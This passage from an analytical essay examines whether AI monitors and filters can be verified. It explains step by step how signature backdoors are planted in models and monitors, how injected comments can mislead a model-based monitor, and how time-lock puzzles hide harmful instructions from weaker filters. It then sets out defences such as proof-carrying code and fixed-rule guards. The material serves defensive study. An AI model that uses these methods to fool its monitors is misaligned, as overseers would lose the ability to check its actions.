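- If *x* < 0, then *a* = 0 and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Each unit can be on or off, so verifying a network with *n* units may require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, just as a program with *n* independent decisions may have 2ⁿ paths. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every problem in this class.

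Many problems are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their tool split on a unit only when it had to, and could often ignore most of the units. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

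The 2026 competition included much larger networks:

| Network | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | What the verifier had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 4,000 | Every point in a box gets the right answer |
| Collision avoidance, from 2017 | 13,000 | The advice obeys stated rules for ranges of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the answer |
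| Largest image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the answer |

Current language models have from billions to more than a trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 7,000 times as large as the biggest image classifier in the competition. It is about 13 million times as large as the larger of the two small vision transformers in the table, which have the same basic architecture as language models. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the two models classified only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

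Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a classifier is to verify. Some problems for the largest classifier involved changing only a single pixel, which is a much smaller task than covering every possible image. A leading verifier with 1,000 seconds per problem ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 image classifier problems, even though researchers had trained those classifiers to be provably robust.

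The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, so verification works well on networks and properties chosen for it. None of those properties comes close to "this monitor detects every attempt to steal data". The proof of seL4, by contrast, covers everything each kernel call does.

Someone who relies on such a result also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up an answer with a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the runner-up, which Claude Code had written over two months, made none. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Rounding can change the network's output near the boundary between two answers, so the proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

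### Testing and hidden backdoors

An evaluator without a proof cannot use Anderson's option of testing the model "exhaustively if necessary", because there are too many possible inputs. If a language model has 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ messages of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may need, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs.

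Testing a sample can reveal common mistakes, but an attacker can plant rare ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can add a backdoor using a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a private key can sign a message but anyone with the public key can check the signature:

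1. The company trains an honest model and creates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a component that checks whether the least important digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest.
3. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.
4. The company sells customers slightly altered applications that contain valid signatures.

To find an input on which the altered and honest models differ, someone without the private key would have to forge a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor by submitting inputs. This is a stronger version of Karger and Schell's trap door with its 72-bit key, because even someone who has seen several backdoored applications can't make a new one. A dishonest supplier could put the same kind of backdoor in a monitor, perhaps hiding the signature in the spacing or choice of words.

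The bank might still find the added component by inspecting the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that also withstand this inspection, in models trained by two simple methods. Both methods start by drawing random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but draws the numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern.

No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that certain problems from cryptography and statistics are hard, as most researchers believe. One of the methods trains a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The proofs do not cover the way companies train language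 models, so inspecting a language model's weights might still reveal a backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who can add a backdoor only by labelling some of the training examples as triggers. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise new triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to get a detector.

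Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender still has to obtain examples of the triggers, and a patient attacker may not use any until the attack that matters.

It therefore matters a great deal who trains the monitor. Anderson's panel wanted cleared staff to write security software for much the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it:

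- The supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the procedure.
- The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
- The customer could add random noise to each input, which would spoil the hidden signature. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes that survive it.

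### Text that persuades the monitor

To meet Anderson's first requirement, a builder can protect a model's weights from tampering like any other program's data. But the monitor also has to read the text of the action it is judging, and an attacker may have written part of it.

A kernel hook compares a file's label with a user's rights, and nothing written in the file can change the comparison. But a language model processes the suspicious text along with its rules, so an attacker could add to a program a comment saying that the security team has already approved it, and the monitor might treat the comment as true. When testers adapt their attacks to a particular model-based monitor, they generally find some that succeed, even if the monitor stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks.

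Such an attacker makes the monitor err without altering it, but the practical effect is similar to tampering because the subject gains influence over the verdict on its own request. A builder can reduce this influence by having trusted code supply the recipient, the file labels and the user's original request, and by withholding the agent's explanation from the monitor. But the monitor must read an edit to judge whether it is sabotage. Reading more of the agent's text helps it understand more but also gives an attacker more chances to mislead it.

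### A filter with less computing power

Checking every request with a large model is expensive, so a company may use a smaller one as a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't catch every harmful request for every possible model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

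In one such puzzle, the sender multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *N*, and publishes *N*, a number *x* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

> *x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*, the remainder when *x*^(2^*t*) is divided by *N*

The solver starts with *x* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder mod *N* each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help much. The sender knows *p* and *q*, so he can compute *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *x*^*e* mod *N*, which equals the solver's result. This takes only a few thousand multiplications even if *t* is a trillion.

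The attack on the filter works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key.
2. He hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. Someone writing a prompt makes many arbitrary choices, such as "quick" or "fast", and each choice can carry a 0 or a 1.
3. The large model recovers these bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
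4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the hidden bits look random, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

A useful filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, so it also accepts nearly all of the disguised ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. In two further versions, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, and no efficient filter can catch the disguised prompts, even one with more computing power than the model.

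Ball and colleagues built a special model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They did not show that ordinary language models solve hidden puzzles. They point out that a flaw in Ethereum contracts had also seemed contrived before a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This example is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how often real filters would fail this way. A more ordinary example of the same gap would be an instruction in a rare language that the large model understands and the filter doesn't.

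The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would have to work out how to make the filter trustworthy. A company might still want two equally capable models, one to act and one to check, if it had better reasons to trust the one that checks.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that examine a model's outputs. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes that an "oracle" the filter can't query determines what counts as harmful. They note that building an output filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise.

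From these results they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which is too broad a conclusion for a monitor that enforces explicit rules on actions. A hidden instruction may get past the filter and persuade the agent to ask for Sarah's *plan*, but the layer that Moon and Varshney verified would still refuse to open the file because it is outside the workspace. The theorems do apply to harm that nobody can define or easily check, which is where people most want a model's judgement.

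### Undecidability and finite rulebooks

Some arguments that monitoring AI is impossible start from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Pérez-Acle applies this proof to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run.

One of his examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved it when he wrote. Similarly, for any program that may or may not stop, someone can write another that runs it and performs the forbidden action if it stops. A gatekeeper that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would solve Turing's problem, so no such gatekeeper exists.

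Giving the gatekeeper more rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a program only if it finds checkable evidence that the program is safe. An attacker can write a program that searches for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the gatekeeper's rules are sound, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action. The program is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper can't approve it. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking code.

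With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proved that any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs. A fast neural network that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" must therefore get some programs wrong.

None of this rules out a conservative gatekeeper. If *O* is the set of programs it must accept, *A* the set it accepts and *P* the set of safe programs, it needs only

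> *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Linux already has such a gatekeeper for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the kernel. It accepts only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Bell and LaPadula's star property is conservative in a similar way, since it also stops harmless programs from writing down.

Conservative rules can reject a lot of harmless work. The simplest one rejects any program that contains the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle tested it on every possible machine of certain small sizes. The rule accepted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

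Programs that are hard to judge seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But an attacker can easily write one that waits longer before doing anything unsafe. A secure gatekeeper therefore has to reject any program it can't prove safe, even if the program looks unlikely to be unsafe.

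A model-based monitor can also answer "not sure", but the same unverified network produces that answer. The eBPF verifier rejects a program when it cannot prove the program safe, whereas a neural network may assign high confidence to a program that an attacker designed to fool it.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives another impossibility argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, once *n* passes some threshold, a fixed and sound proof system can't establish the combined statement "this case obeys the policy and its complexity exceeds *n*". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity.

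The conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier doesn't need to prove anything about complexity. A long file of random characters is about as complex as a file of that length can be, but a monitor can easily prove that saving it in /work obeys a rule that allows writing there.

### Measuring how often the monitor fails

When nobody can prove that a monitor never fails, testers can try to put an upper bound on how often it does. If it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

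| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that safety-critical control systems typically need a failure rate below one in a billion. They consider testing alone insufficient to show this. At one test a second, 3 billion tests would take 95 years. Running many copies of an AI monitor in parallel makes testing much faster, so the number of tests is less of an obstacle than for an aircraft.

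More seriously, the bound applies only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker chooses inputs that make the monitor fail. A monitor with a signature backdoor could pass all 3 billion tests and still approve anything its supplier wanted. Even without a backdoor, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Statistical bounds are therefore much more useful for accidental errors than for attacks, unless something also limits the attacker's attempts.

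Similar methods can help with networks that are too large to verify exactly. Two tools in the 2026 competition offered conformal prediction, which runs a network on a sample of inputs and uses the results to calculate a range that should contain new outputs with a stated probability. It works better on large networks, but Ladner and colleagues note that it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

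Researchers can sometimes shorten a proof about a neural network by first using mechanistic interpretability to work out how the network does its task. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this on very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is. This is feasible for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, since there are 64⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million, but not for lists of 20 numbers, of which there are about 10³⁶. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. The proof then has to show that larger numbers get enough extra weight and that the rest of the network can't cancel the effect.

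The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that fitted no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each irregularity, and together these assumptions weaken the guarantee. A large language model would presumably have far more irregularities. The network's task also had an exact right answer, which the question "is this action harmful?" does not.

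### Checking a large model's answers with a small program

A builder doesn't have to verify a model if a simpler program can verify each of its answers, but some answers are harder to check than others. In the neural network competition, when a tool finds an input that breaks a property, the organisers can confirm it by running the network on that input. If a tool reports that no such input exists, the organisers have nothing comparable to check and may learn of a mistake only when another tool finds such an input. They hope eventually to require proofs for these answers.

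The same idea works for programs. In proof-carrying code, a program's supplier also provides a proof that the program obeys the policy, and a small checker examines the proof before the program runs. Suppose Sarah's agent writes a script to tidy her project, along with a proof that the script changes files only in /work. If an injected instruction makes the agent add a line that alters *plan*, the claim about /work becomes false, and a correct checker will reject any proof of it.

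The model that wrote the script and the proof can be enormous, unreliable or hostile, because it is outside the trusted computing base. The checker might have only a few thousand lines, so people could analyse it completely. The xv6 researchers relied on a proof checker in this way to verify 1.6 million lines written by AI agents. Those agents have also made proofs so much easier to produce that an agent could plausibly supply one with an everyday script.

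This approach rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof instead of trying to judge every program, so the undecidability results don't rule it out. It still needs an exact policy. The checker can verify that a script deletes files only in /work, but not that Sarah no longer needs those files.

### Putting simpler guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building systems that remain safe when their AI components fail. Traditional safety engineering mainly tries to prevent faults, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how a component works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. They would instead surround the AI with "guards", simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs. A guard may itself use AI if an even simpler guard checks it, and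 the chain ends with conventionally engineered and verified software.

Some guards need AI to interpret their surroundings. A guard that stops a self-driving car before a collision has to locate the other cars, which is difficult without machine learning. A guard against disclosing private information has to recognise that information in ordinary sentences, which is similarly difficult.

For these cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of defence that work in different ways. Two monitors that each miss 1 percent of attacks will together miss 0.01 percent if their mistakes are independent. But if both were trained on similar data, one cleverly worded message may fool both, and the combined miss rate could remain close to 1 percent.

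The safest arrangement lets a model-based monitor refuse actions that the fixed rules allow, but never allow actions that they forbid. An attacker who fools the model then gains only what the fixed rules already allow. If the model refuses too much, it hinders work, but the fixed limits still hold. Linux's security modules have the same relationship to its ordinary file permissions.

If the model can approve exceptions to the fixed rules, it joins the trusted computing base, like Bell and LaPadula's trusted subjects. A model acting as the judge in Kairos has this power, so once it releases an effect, safety depends on a judgement that nobody can verify. An evaluator should therefore ask for a list of everything the model can release on its own, and check whether a person must approve irreversible actions.
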